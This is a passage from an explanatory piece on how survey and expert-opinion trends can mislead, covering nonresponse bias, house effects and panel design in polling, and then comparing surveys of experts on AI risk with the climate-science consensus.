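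A shift in what respondents take a word to mean can produce a trend by itself. Suppose that 30% of people worry about robots and 50% worry about chatbots, and that neither figure ever changes. If the share of respondents who think of chatbots when they read "AI" grows from 10% to 80%, and the rest think of robots, measured concern rises from 32% to 46%. Every survey that used the word "AI" would show the increase, even if each organisation sampled carefully and kept its wording constant. The increase would be genuine in the sense that people would be more worried about what they now call AI, but it would not mean that anyone had become more worried about a particular technology.

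*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports on an American survey whose questions were meant to make sense to ordinary people for decades. For that reason, the main survey avoided naming particular systems or companies. Such abstract wording keeps a question from going out of date, but it also leaves respondents to decide for themselves what counts as AI in any given year.

Questions about a consequence are less exposed to this problem. According to Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, the share of British adults who were fairly or very worried that their own type of work would be automated in their lifetime rose from 18% in 2019 to 28% in early 2025. Respondents could answer without deciding whether a robot or a chatbot would take over the work. The period still matters, since asking about five years instead of a lifetime can change the result considerably.

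A survey organisation can also check whether a word's meaning has changed by splitting its sample in every wave. Half the respondents read the word "AI", and the other half read a description of one technology, such as computer programs that write text. If concern rises only among those who read "AI", the word has probably changed meaning. The check becomes less reliable over long periods, because a program that writes text can do far more in 2026 than it could in 2022, and people may have good reason to worry about it more.

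## When bias cancels in a trend and when it creates one

A survey can get the level wrong every year and still measure the change correctly. Its result in any year, *y*, is the true share in the target population, *θ*, plus a bias *b* and a sampling error *e*. Subtracting the first year from the second gives

*y*₂ − *y*₁ = (*θ*₂ − *θ*₁) + (*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁),

or, in words,

observed change = true change + change in bias + noise.

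A constant bias cancels when you subtract one year's result from another's. But if nobody has changed their mind, a survey that is two points too high in the first year and eight points too high in the second will still show a six-point rise.

Bradley and colleagues found that the Delphi–Facebook survey's error in estimating vaccination grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May, which distorted the trend. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the survey's critics, argues that the survey can still track the pandemic if its biases stay constant or change slowly, but that condition did not hold for vaccination in those months. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) also looks for cases where the survey captures relative changes.

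A bias can grow like this even if people's willingness to answer stays the same. Suppose vaccinated people are always 2.1 times as likely to respond as everyone else, which is roughly the ratio for May. The survey will be 5 points too high when 5% of adults have had a dose and almost 18 points too high when half have. A constant ratio can also exaggerate the growth of a concern that few people hold at first. If worried people are always 1.5 times as likely to answer, a true rise from 10% to 20% shows up as 13 points, while a rise from 40% to 50% shows up as exactly ten.

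If selection into the sample changes over time, a survey can show a trend where there is none. For example, if 40% of the population is worried throughout, but worried people go from being 1.5 times as likely as others to be in the sample to twice as likely, the share of respondents who are worried rises from 50% to 57%.

### The swing of October 2012

In mid-September 2012, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in the average of American presidential polls. They first debated on 3 October, and most commentators thought Obama did badly. Over the following week, Romney led in nine of twelve polls, Obama led in two and one was tied. The agreement among most of the polls made it look as though voters had switched.

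Gelman, Goel and colleagues concluded in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that most of the swing never happened. Part of their evidence comes from two Pew polls. Among registered voters, Obama led by 51% to 42% in mid-September, and the candidates were tied at 46% just after the debate. But the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, while the share who recalled voting for his opponent that year, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. Across polling organisations, Obama's support tended to fall more where the share of Democrats in the sample fell more.

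Either the debate had changed people's memories and party loyalties, or different people were answering. Pew questioned a new sample each time, so its polls can't show which happened. Gelman and colleagues therefore used a daily survey they had run on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform, where the same people could answer repeatedly. They analysed 83,283 users who had taken part at least once before the debate and gave about four interviews each.

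The Xbox sample was 93% male, and two-thirds of it was under 30. To correct for this, Gelman and colleagues divided the electorate into thousands of cells, such as white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California. They used a statistical model to estimate support for Obama in each cell, drawing on data from similar cells when a cell had few respondents. They then weighted each estimate by the cell's share of voters in the 2008 exit poll.

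When the poll was adjusted only for age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it had in the media polls. Adding party, ideology and 2008 vote cut the fall to between two and three points and left Obama ahead throughout the campaign. Respondents had given this information when they first joined, so the debate could not have influenced it. But a pollster who weights on *current* party affiliation could erase a real swing if voters change their party and their candidate together.

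Gelman and colleagues estimated that only 0.5% of people switched from Obama to Romney after the debate and 0.2% switched the other way, based on 12,425 people who answered in both the week before and the week after. About 3% changed their answer in some way, most often from Obama to undecided or a minor candidate.

A panel run by the research organisation RAND provided a further check. It asked 3,666 people every week how likely they were to vote for each candidate, paid them two dollars an interview, and got answers from about 80%. Obama's share of the two-party vote in this panel bottomed out at 51% after the debate. In Pew's polls, which typically had response rates below 10%, it fell from 55% to 48%. (The second figure is lower than the tie among registered voters implies, probably because it covers likely voters.)

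The Xbox users were not representative of the electorate, but their adjusted answers on the eve of the election gave Obama 52% of the two-party vote, close to the result. People who stop answering polls might also be less likely to vote, in which case the unadjusted polls would have reflected a real change. But by the third debate Democrats were again answering the Xbox survey at their earlier rate, so any such effect was brief. The unadjusted polls showed the correct direction of the change in support but probably more than doubled its size.

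### Why a dozen polls made the same mistake

The pollsters drew separate samples, but they all depended on voters' willingness to talk to them, and the debate changed that willingness for all the polls in the same week. Weighting by age, sex, race and education could not correct for this, because Democrats were less likely to answer than Republicans who matched them on all four.

A small change in willingness to respond can shift a poll's result. If voters are evenly split and Obama's supporters become 15% less likely to respond than Romney's, his measured share falls from 50% to 46%. If both groups started with a response rate of 9%, his supporters' rate would only have to fall to just under 8%.

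The same thing seems to have happened four years later, on a smaller scale. Rivers (2016), in *Beware the phantom swings*, reports that after a damaging recording of Donald Trump came out, his supporters were 4% less likely than Hillary Clinton's to take part in YouGov's polls. After the FBI reopened its investigation into Clinton's emails, her supporters were 3% less likely to respond than Trump's. But a 4% gap moves the lead by only about two points, so it can't explain all of the ten-point swings some polls showed that autumn. Rivers was also YouGov's chief scientist, and he was explaining why its polls were steadier than its rivals'.

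YouGov's repeat interviews are stronger evidence. After the first debate of 2016, it reinterviewed 2,132 people who had stated their voting intentions a month earlier and found that Clinton's lead had really grown, by almost four points. YouGov also asked 1,597 panel members how they had voted in 2012 and compared their answers with what they had said just after that election. About 95% gave the same answer, and the errors favoured Obama by only about a point. Faulty memory is therefore unlikely to have caused the five-point shifts in recalled vote in Pew's 2012 polls.

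Risk surveys can't easily use this remedy because they have no official result to weight on. If a widely reported accident makes worried people more willing to respond, every survey that month may show a rise in worry. The best protection is to survey the same people again and get most of them to respond, as RAND did. Studies of expert forecasts can similarly compare only the experts who took part in both rounds.

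### When false answers become more common

A bias can also change because more of the panel answers dishonestly. This seems to have happened with the supposed revival of churchgoing in England and Wales. YouGov has since said it did not properly apply some of its anti-fraud checks in the 2024 survey. That survey also set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity, to get enough young people from each ethnic group. Fraudsters tend to claim to belong to such hard-to-reach groups because they expect to get more surveys and rewards, so the 2024 sample was unusually exposed to fraud.

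Other opt-in surveys had seemed to support the revival. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* describes several that found young adults to be surprisingly religious. Most measured a level rather than a trend, but one of YouGov's own surveys showed belief in God among 18- to 24-year-olds nearly tripling, from 16% in mid-2021 to 45% in January 2025. In contrast, the Labour Force Survey, which samples addresses at random and covers more than 50,000 people in a typical quarter, showed the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who call themselves Christian falling from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025. The opt-in surveys agreed because they recruited people in similar ways.

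### How noisy a change is

Even if bias stays constant, sampling error remains. The margin of error mentioned earlier for a change between two samples of 1,000, about 4.4 points, comes from adding the variances of the two results. With answers near 50%, the total is

0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000 = 0.0005.

The square root is 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 4.4 points. An apparent rise of four points could therefore easily be due to chance.

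In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Jackman calculated how many people pollsters need to survey to detect a change. With about 1,200 people in each sample, a true four-point change has an even chance of being statistically significant. A 95% chance requires about 4,000 people per sample for a four-point change and 65,000 for a one-point change.

Surveying the same people twice helps with noise as well as bias. If the correlation between their answers in the two years is *c*, the variance of the change is 1 − *c* times what it would be with two separate samples. At *c* = 0.7, the margin of error on the change for 1,000 people falls from 4.4 points to 2.4.

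When a survey draws a new sample each year, an error in one year's sample affects two consecutive changes. If the 2025 sample happens to include too many worried people, the survey will overstate any rise from 2024 and understate any rise to 2026. Worry can then appear to rise and fall even if it stayed the same.

### Why the biggest riser is usually overstated

Surveys often cover dozens of risks, and the one that rose most gets the headline. But the margin of error applies to a risk chosen in advance, not to one picked because it rose.

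Suppose a survey asks 1,000 new people each year to rate thirty risks, about half call each one serious, and opinion doesn't change. Sampling error alone will give the measured year-to-year changes a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points. The largest of thirty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the risk with the biggest rise will typically appear to have gained 4.6 points. There is a 53% chance that at least one risk will appear to rise by more than 4.4 points. Real answers about different risks are correlated, which changes these figures somewhat.

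If some risks really rise and others fall, the risk with the biggest measured rise has probably risen, but its rise will still look too large. Suppose the true changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points. Sampling error, with a standard deviation of 2.24 points, raises the standard deviation of the measured changes to √(3² + 2.24²), or 3.74, and the biggest measured rise averages 7.6 points. Real differences account for only 9/14 of the variance in the measured changes, so the best estimate of that risk's true rise is 9/14 of 7.6, or 4.9 points. With 4,000 people a year, real differences would account for 88% of the variance instead of 64%.

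A second survey is a good check on the biggest rise in the first. If both surveys contained only noise, the chance that the same risk would rise most in both would be one in thirty, while the chance that a given risk would move in the same direction in both would be one in two. Agreement on which risk rose most is therefore much stronger evidence against chance than agreement on direction, although a shared change in bias could still explain it. The second survey's result for the risk that rose most in the first is a fairer estimate of the size of the rise, because nobody chose that result for being large. But if a reader notices the two surveys only because AI rose most in both, both figures are probably too high.

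Measuring a trend by changes in rank causes a different distortion. If the risks from fifth to twelfth place are all within four points of each other, a gain of just over four points can move the twelfth up seven places. A risk already in first place can gain the same amount without moving.

### New lists and new ways of interviewing

Survey organisers regularly update their lists of risks, and this can produce a trend by itself. Suppose people pick their top three risks, and 12% choose "misuse of AI" while 9% choose "accidents with AI". If the organisers merge these into "AI" the next year, as many as 21% may choose it even if nobody has changed their mind. Removing a risk that used to rank above AI also lifts AI by a place.

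*The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson, 2017) treats two results as comparable only if the question, the answer options and the sampling design are the same. By that standard, a survey that changes its list of answer options starts a new series. An organisation can connect the two series by giving each list to a random half of its sample in the year of the change, though the smaller samples make that year's estimates noisier.

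A change in interview method can distort a trend just as much. In Jackman's study of the 2004 Australian election, polls by Roy Morgan, nearly all of them face to face, understated support for the governing Coalition by 4.9 points, while three telephone pollsters understated it by 1.3 points on average. A firm that switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews might have shown a false rise of 3.6 points, more than the roughly two points the Coalition actually gained during the campaign. Jackman warns that the gap may come from differences in sampling and weighting rather than from the interviews themselves.

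The British Social Attitudes survey, which contradicted the churchgoing revival, also has a break of this kind. According to NatCen's *No revival in sight*, interviewers visited people at home until 2020, and most respondents have answered online since then. The share of adults who attend a Christian service every week fell from 8% in 2018 to 5% in 2024, which NatCen attributes to the pandemic. The switch may explain some of the fall, if people are more willing to say online than to an interviewer that they don't go to church. The years since the switch are a better test of the revival, and they show little change. Among adults under 35, weekly attendance was 3% in 2021 and 4% in 2025.

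When one survey changes its method, analysts can sometimes estimate the effect by comparing it with surveys that didn't change. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (freerangestats.info, 2017) does this for a pollster that began to include an online sample, by allowing its bias to shift from that date. If every pollster had changed methods at once, there would have been no stable polls for comparison.

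### Combining surveys into one trend

The most common way to combine surveys treats each result as the sum of three parts:

survey result = common trend + house effect + noise.

A *house effect* is the lasting difference between one survey organisation's results and those of others. Jackman estimated house effects in 66 Australian polls from five organisations, using a model in which support on each day equals support on the day before plus a small random step. The estimate for each day therefore also draws on polls from nearby days. Differences between organisations accounted for 41% of the variation in the published figures, while a smooth time trend on its own explained about 1%. Someone who compared one firm's July poll with another firm's September poll would mostly have been measuring the difference between the firms.

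The polls alone can't determine both the level of support and the house effects. Adding three points to the common trend on every day and subtracting three from every house effect leaves all the predicted poll results unchanged. Jackman therefore fixed the final day at the actual result, 52.74% for the Coalition, and writes that without such an anchor "the model unravels". The usual alternative is to assume that the house effects average zero. In 2004 that would have been wrong by 2.8 points, because most of the pollsters erred in the same direction. If the house effects are constant, though, this error doesn't affect the trend, because it shifts every day's estimate by the same amount.

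Stimson's method handles questions that differ too much to share a scale. He developed it to track how liberal or conservative Americans are about government policy, using 154 survey questions from 1952 to 2016. Most of these questions appeared in only a few years, so two-thirds of the possible combinations of question and year had no data. He therefore compared each question only with itself, using the ratio between two years. McGann (2014), in *Estimating the Political Center*, identifies the key assumption that this ratio estimates the relative mood of the two years.

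The ratios can then form a chain. Suppose one survey finds 40% worried about AI in 2024 and 44% in 2025, a ratio of 1.10. Another survey, with a different question, finds 60% in 2025 and 63% in 2026, a ratio of 1.05. If the index for 2026 is 100, then 2025 is 100/1.05, or 95.2, and 2024 is 95.2/1.10, or 86.6. The index rises by about 15% over the two years, even though neither survey covered both 2024 and 2026. With more questions, Stimson averages the ratios, works through the years backwards and forwards, and gives more weight to questions that move with the rest. He also smooths the series because he thinks opinion changes more gradually than samples suggest. Smoothing is reasonable for broad policy attitudes, but it could flatten a sudden real jump after a disaster.

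Ratios and differences remove different errors. If a survey is always ten points too high, a true rise from 20% to 30% appears as a rise from 30% to 40%. The difference is still ten points, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.33. If the survey inflates every result by half, the same rise appears as 30% to 45%, so the ratio is still 1.5 but the difference grows to 15 points. The ratio also depends on which answer the analyst counts. In the chain above, the first survey's share of worried people grew by 10%, while its share of people who were not worried shrank by about 7%.

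### A drift that every survey shares

Neither method can detect a bias that grows in all the surveys at once. Suppose concern rises by ten points in one case while every survey's bias stays constant. In another, concern doesn't change, but every survey's bias grows by ten points. Each survey would give the same results in both cases, so no calculation based only on those results can distinguish them.

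Jackman's model would attribute the whole ten points to the common trend, because it assumes that house effects are constant. More surveys would narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer. Stimson's method would make a similar mistake: if a shared drift inflates every result by 10%, all the ratios are 1.10 and the index rises by 10%. It would also give more weight to the questions most affected by the drift, because they move together.

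Jackman checked the assumption by asking each polling organisation whether it had kept its procedures the same during the campaign, and they said they had. But in 2012 the bias changed because voters' behaviour changed, which can happen even when a pollster keeps the same procedures. Elections at both the start and end of the period would show how much the shared bias had changed, but not when. For opinions about risk, the closest substitute for an election is a survey that the suspected drift would not affect, such as a panel with a high response rate.

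### Treating an estimated trend as a fact

A series that combines many surveys is still inexact, but researchers can easily treat it as exact. *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty* (Tai, Hu and Solt, 2022) re-examined two prominent studies that did so. Both combined surveys from more than a hundred countries to estimate public support for democracy. One found that public support helps democracy survive. The other found that support falls when a country becomes more democratic and rises when democracy weakens.

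Tai and colleagues repeated the analyses many times, drawing a different plausible version of the series each time instead of always using the best estimate. Neither finding remained statistically significant, even after they added about a third more survey data, which made the estimates more precise. In 2024 they corrected several problems in their own data, including nineteen national surveys whose samples overrepresented cities, and reached the same conclusions. They acknowledge that the original claims may still be true, but these surveys don't provide the evidence for them.

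The same caution applies to comparing an index of concern about AI with, say, the number of reported accidents. Drawing plausible versions of the index accounts for sampling error and the other uncertainties in the model, but not for a drift that the model assumes is absent, so even the wider margins of error may be too narrow.

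## What agreement among experts adds

Most of the public learns about AI from the news, so their agreement is weak evidence about the danger itself. Experts may know more, so when many of them call a risk serious, that could be evidence about the danger as well as about opinion. The strength of that evidence depends on how they came to agree.

### Why experts converge

The best reason for experts to agree is that they have seen the same evidence. If a hundred researchers study the same test results and reach the same conclusion, they have probably read the results correctly. But if the tests were flawed, all hundred will be wrong.

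Experts can also agree because they had similar training. In all three of their surveys, Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform humans significantly sooner than those with one from North America. A survey of only one of these groups could easily make the field look more united than it is.

People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI poses no serious danger is unlikely to make a career of reducing that danger. Even among AI researchers in general, those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. They may have become worried by studying the subject, or studied it because they were already worried.

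Experts also read one another, and may adopt a respected colleague's estimate instead of making their own. Incentives can then discourage them from changing a shared opinion. Researchers at companies that sell AI have some reason to understate its dangers, while those whose grants pay for studying the dangers have some reason to overstate them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

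Shared training and incentives may not be the main reason experts agree. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions more than 300 experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the first three waves, it compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. These groups have different training and employers, though they could still have read the same papers.

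### Whether a borrowed opinion counts

Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion taken from someone else is evidence at all. Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that a listener should not simply count how many people hold a view. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A blind follower would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of that agreement is 1. The philosopher Adam Elga called the general idea that an extra opinion counts only so far as it is independent "completely uncontroversial".

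In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady objected that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the idea that dependent opinions carry no weight. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett uses a logic exam to explain Lackey's argument. Anna, Beth and Chad are about equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite one, and Chad copies Beth. Another student who wants to cheat seems to have no reason to prefer Beth's answer just because two people wrote it down.

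Lackey replies that Chad's agreement is some evidence for Beth's answer if he checked her reasoning, or at least considered whether she was reliable before trusting her. If he copied her without thinking, his opinion adds no evidence, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality and sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

Some invented numbers show how much checking might add. Suppose Beth is right 80% of the time, and Chad looks over her answers, accepting 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, and raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 84%. If Chad were as reliable as Beth and had solved the problem alone, his agreement would have raised it to 94%.

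Barnett accepts much of this but argues that rationality can't explain every case. In his counterexample, there are two methods of telling a chicken's sex, each correct 90% of the time. Dawn uses one and judges a chicken to be female, while millions of people use the other and judge it to be male. All of them are rational and equally reliable, and nobody has copied anybody. Yet the millions together deserve no more weight than Dawn, because once you know what one of them thinks, you know what the rest think.

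Barnett counts one opinion as completely dependent on another if you could have predicted the first with certainty from the second. This seems right, and it explains why a shared method can be as damaging as copying. Everyone here can also accept that Chad's careful check adds a few percentage points and his blind copying adds nothing. The remaining disagreement is mainly over whether to call a careful copier "dependent".

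If a reader could have predicted the answer from the list of experts surveyed, the fiftieth expert who gives it adds very little evidence.

### When experts see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested the effect of other people's opinions in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, and to revise each estimate several times. Between rounds, some students saw no one else's estimates, some saw their group's average estimate, and some saw every estimate.

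Students who saw other people's estimates made their own more similar and grew more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

A simple identity helps to explain why this can mislead. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of the estimates.

Suppose the true figure is 100 and four people guess 60, 80, 120 and 180. Their average is 110. If everyone then moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 85, 95, 115 and 145. The typical individual error (root mean square) falls from 47 to 25, but the average is still 110. Because the spread of the answers has halved, anyone who judges the group's reliability by that spread will think it has become twice as precise.

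The students exchanged only numbers, and experts who exchange reasons may do better. In the *Delphi method*, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and arguments, and answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put 272 experts through up to three such rounds between September and November 2025. They argue that the method removes artificial disagreement, such as when two people understand a definition differently, and that anonymity protects against conformity and deference to status.

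Both benefits are plausible, but a Delphi panel's final answers are no longer separate opinions. Saeri and colleagues showed the experts histograms of the earlier ratings, much as Lorenz and colleagues showed students the earlier estimates. The first round therefore better measures what the experts thought independently, while the last better measures what they think after hearing the arguments. Treating the last round as 272 separate judgements would count some judgements more than once.

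The experts on the panel agreed that AI users and the wider public are highly vulnerable to most of the risks, but they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, even after reading each other's reasons.

### Different experts, different questions

Surveys of AI experts have produced headline figures from 3% to 50%. The table sets out who answered and what they answered.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
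|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | 15% | Probability that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv | 4.3% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
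| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | 20%, where known | Probability of catastrophe within five years, for each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 of the risks |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers | Unknown | Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Kestin and Soares | Audience at a Harvard book talk | Self-selected | Probability that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or severe disempowerment | Median between 40% and 60% |

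The two large surveys of researchers conflict less than they seem to, because their extinction figures measure different things. The 3.4% from O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, is a share of people, while the 5% from Grace and colleagues is a probability. O'Donovan and colleagues present their figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, but a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. Misinformation was the scenario that Grace's respondents most often said deserved serious concern (86%), and disinformation was among the three harms that O'Donovan's respondents most often picked from a list.

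The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. Extinction and loss of control would still be a minority worry, though less negligible.

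The two surveys agree fairly well on the overall outlook. Only 9% of O'Donovan's respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and 68% of those in the other survey thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

The summit's median is five times that of Grace and colleagues, but the two surveys asked different people different questions. The summit's organisers describe its attendees as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, and people who dismiss these dangers had little reason to attend. The summit's question covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, by 2100. Grace and colleagues set no date and told respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist.

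Differences between the two populations probably explain more of the gap than differences in wording. Grace and colleagues also asked three more direct questions about extinction or severe disempowerment, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. Changes in wording at most doubled the median within one population, so similar changes are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between two. We could settle this only by asking both groups the same question.

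Reading one another's work may also have influenced the experts' answers to the summit survey. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their similar views and had circulated memos in favour of more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans. In the survey, 73% of respondents wanted more of this work. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos.

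Saeri and colleagues' figures look even higher given their five-year horizon. Part of the reason is that they defined catastrophe broadly, including more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Experts also rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so as few as 34 people rated some of them. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually concerned, and that specialists may be most concerned about their own field.

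### What the AI Impacts surveys show about change

Among these, only Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts had repeated their questions, so their series is the best evidence on whether AI researchers are becoming more worried. Its results support three different answers to that question.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of extremely bad outcomes | – | 14% | 9% |
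| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median hardly moves because so many people choose round numbers. It stays at 5% as long as more than half of respondents answer 5% or more and fewer than half answer above 5%. In 2022, 48% answered at least 10%, so the median would have doubled if a few more people had done the same. In 2023 that share fell to 38%, but the median was still 5%.

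Researchers therefore became somewhat less pessimistic in a year when AI was constantly in the news, while their support for safety research held steady. The sample grew from two venues to six between those surveys, but respondents from the original two had opinions very similar to the rest. In 2019, another team asked researchers from the same two venues a similar question and found a median of 2%, so results may differ as much between survey teams as they do over time.

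AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, but had not published the results by October 2025.

### A dispute over method

The AI Impacts survey has attracted more criticism than the others. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, said that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that human-level AI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

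AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey mainly against the charge that worried people were more likely to answer. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction.

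This answers the concern about selection well, but it weakens the case for treating the 5% as expert knowledge. If people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, research experience may have little to do with the answer. A round number that sounds small but not dismissive would be a natural choice for anyone. AI Impacts describes the forecasts as rough estimates but argues that they are still useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, and the survey is sufficient for that purpose.

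Dietterich's point about the assumption matters less than it seems, because the median answer was also 5% for one of the direct questions that didn't tell people to assume human-level AI. That question was how likely future AI advances are to cause extinction or severe disempowerment.

AI Impacts also criticises the survey by its critics, O'Donovan and colleagues. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but they invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. They offered no payment and acknowledge that people who like answering such questions may not be typical. A low response rate doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but AI Impacts did more to check for bias.

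### Asking the same experts again

LEAP avoids some of these problems because several groups answer the same questions at the same time. In the ninth wave, from May to June 2026, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

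The agreement between experts and superforecasters is informative because the institute chose the experts for their knowledge of AI and the superforecasters for their forecasting record. The two groups do not agree about every danger. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a period of almost 25 years, and people can agree that an AI error will bring down a power grid at some point without agreeing about larger disasters.

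A group can give a high probability of harm from AI and still be optimistic about AI overall. In the previous wave, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Superforecasters also gave the highest probability of a major accident. The public may have given a lower probability simply because it expects AI to advance more slowly.

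The Delphi panel's estimates look very high beside these. LEAP's experts gave even odds that a major harm event, if one happens at all, will happen by 2035. Multiplying this by their 62% gives a chance of roughly 31% by that year. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, even though its threshold was a million deaths and LEAP's was 50. The Delphi definition also included damage that LEAP's did not, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Two panels of experts can therefore both report "serious risk" and hold very different beliefs.

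LEAP has also started to repeat its questions. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average forecasts of people who answered both times.

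| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered twice, so the rise can't come from a change in who responded, as much of the apparent swing to Romney did in 2012. But the changes are small. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by that much.

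Repeat interviews don't make the experts and superforecasters independent of each other. Both groups followed the same news, and during the second survey the research group METR reported that Anthropic's new Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. The gap between the groups also halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters may have seen the same evidence and caught up, or they may have moved towards what experts were saying, and the averages fit both explanations.

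All the groups also answered the same questionnaire, and by the eighth wave, months of questions about AI could have made its effects seem larger. The public's forecasts barely moved, which is a partial check on this, because a flaw in the questionnaire should have raised them too. The check would fail if experts and superforecasters reacted to the questions differently from the public. The scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so higher forecasts don't show that anyone became more worried.

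### What climate scientists can point to

Agreement among climate scientists is probably the best-studied case of expert consensus. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016) compared several studies of what share of climate experts accept that humans are causing recent global warming. The results ranged from 90% to 100%, depending on the question, the timing and the choice of experts, and several were close to 97%. Some studies polled scientists, while others classified the abstracts of published papers or collected public statements. Bad wording in a poll wouldn't affect a count of papers, so the agreement between the studies is strong evidence that the consensus exists.

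The economist Richard Tol disputed the 97% figure and cited surveys with much lower agreement. Cook and colleagues replied that these surveys included people who were not climate experts, such as economic geologists, 47% of whom had accepted human influence in one poll. Agreement rose with expertise in climate science. Tol had also counted papers that took no position as failing to endorse the consensus. In the best-known count, about two-thirds of nearly 12,000 summaries took no position, so counting them this way lowers the figure to about 33%. Cook and colleagues pointed out that, by the same rule, there would be no consensus on plate tectonics, because geologists seldom affirm it. The reply is convincing, although many of those replying were defending their own studies.

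Climate scientists could still have come to agree through training, selection or reading each other's work, just as AI experts could. Measuring their agreement in several ways doesn't rule this out, but separate lines of physical evidence do, and an outsider who distrusts the scientists can check the measurements. Thermometers on land, instruments at sea and shrinking glaciers all show warming, and a fault in one would not affect the others. The upper atmosphere has also cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun.

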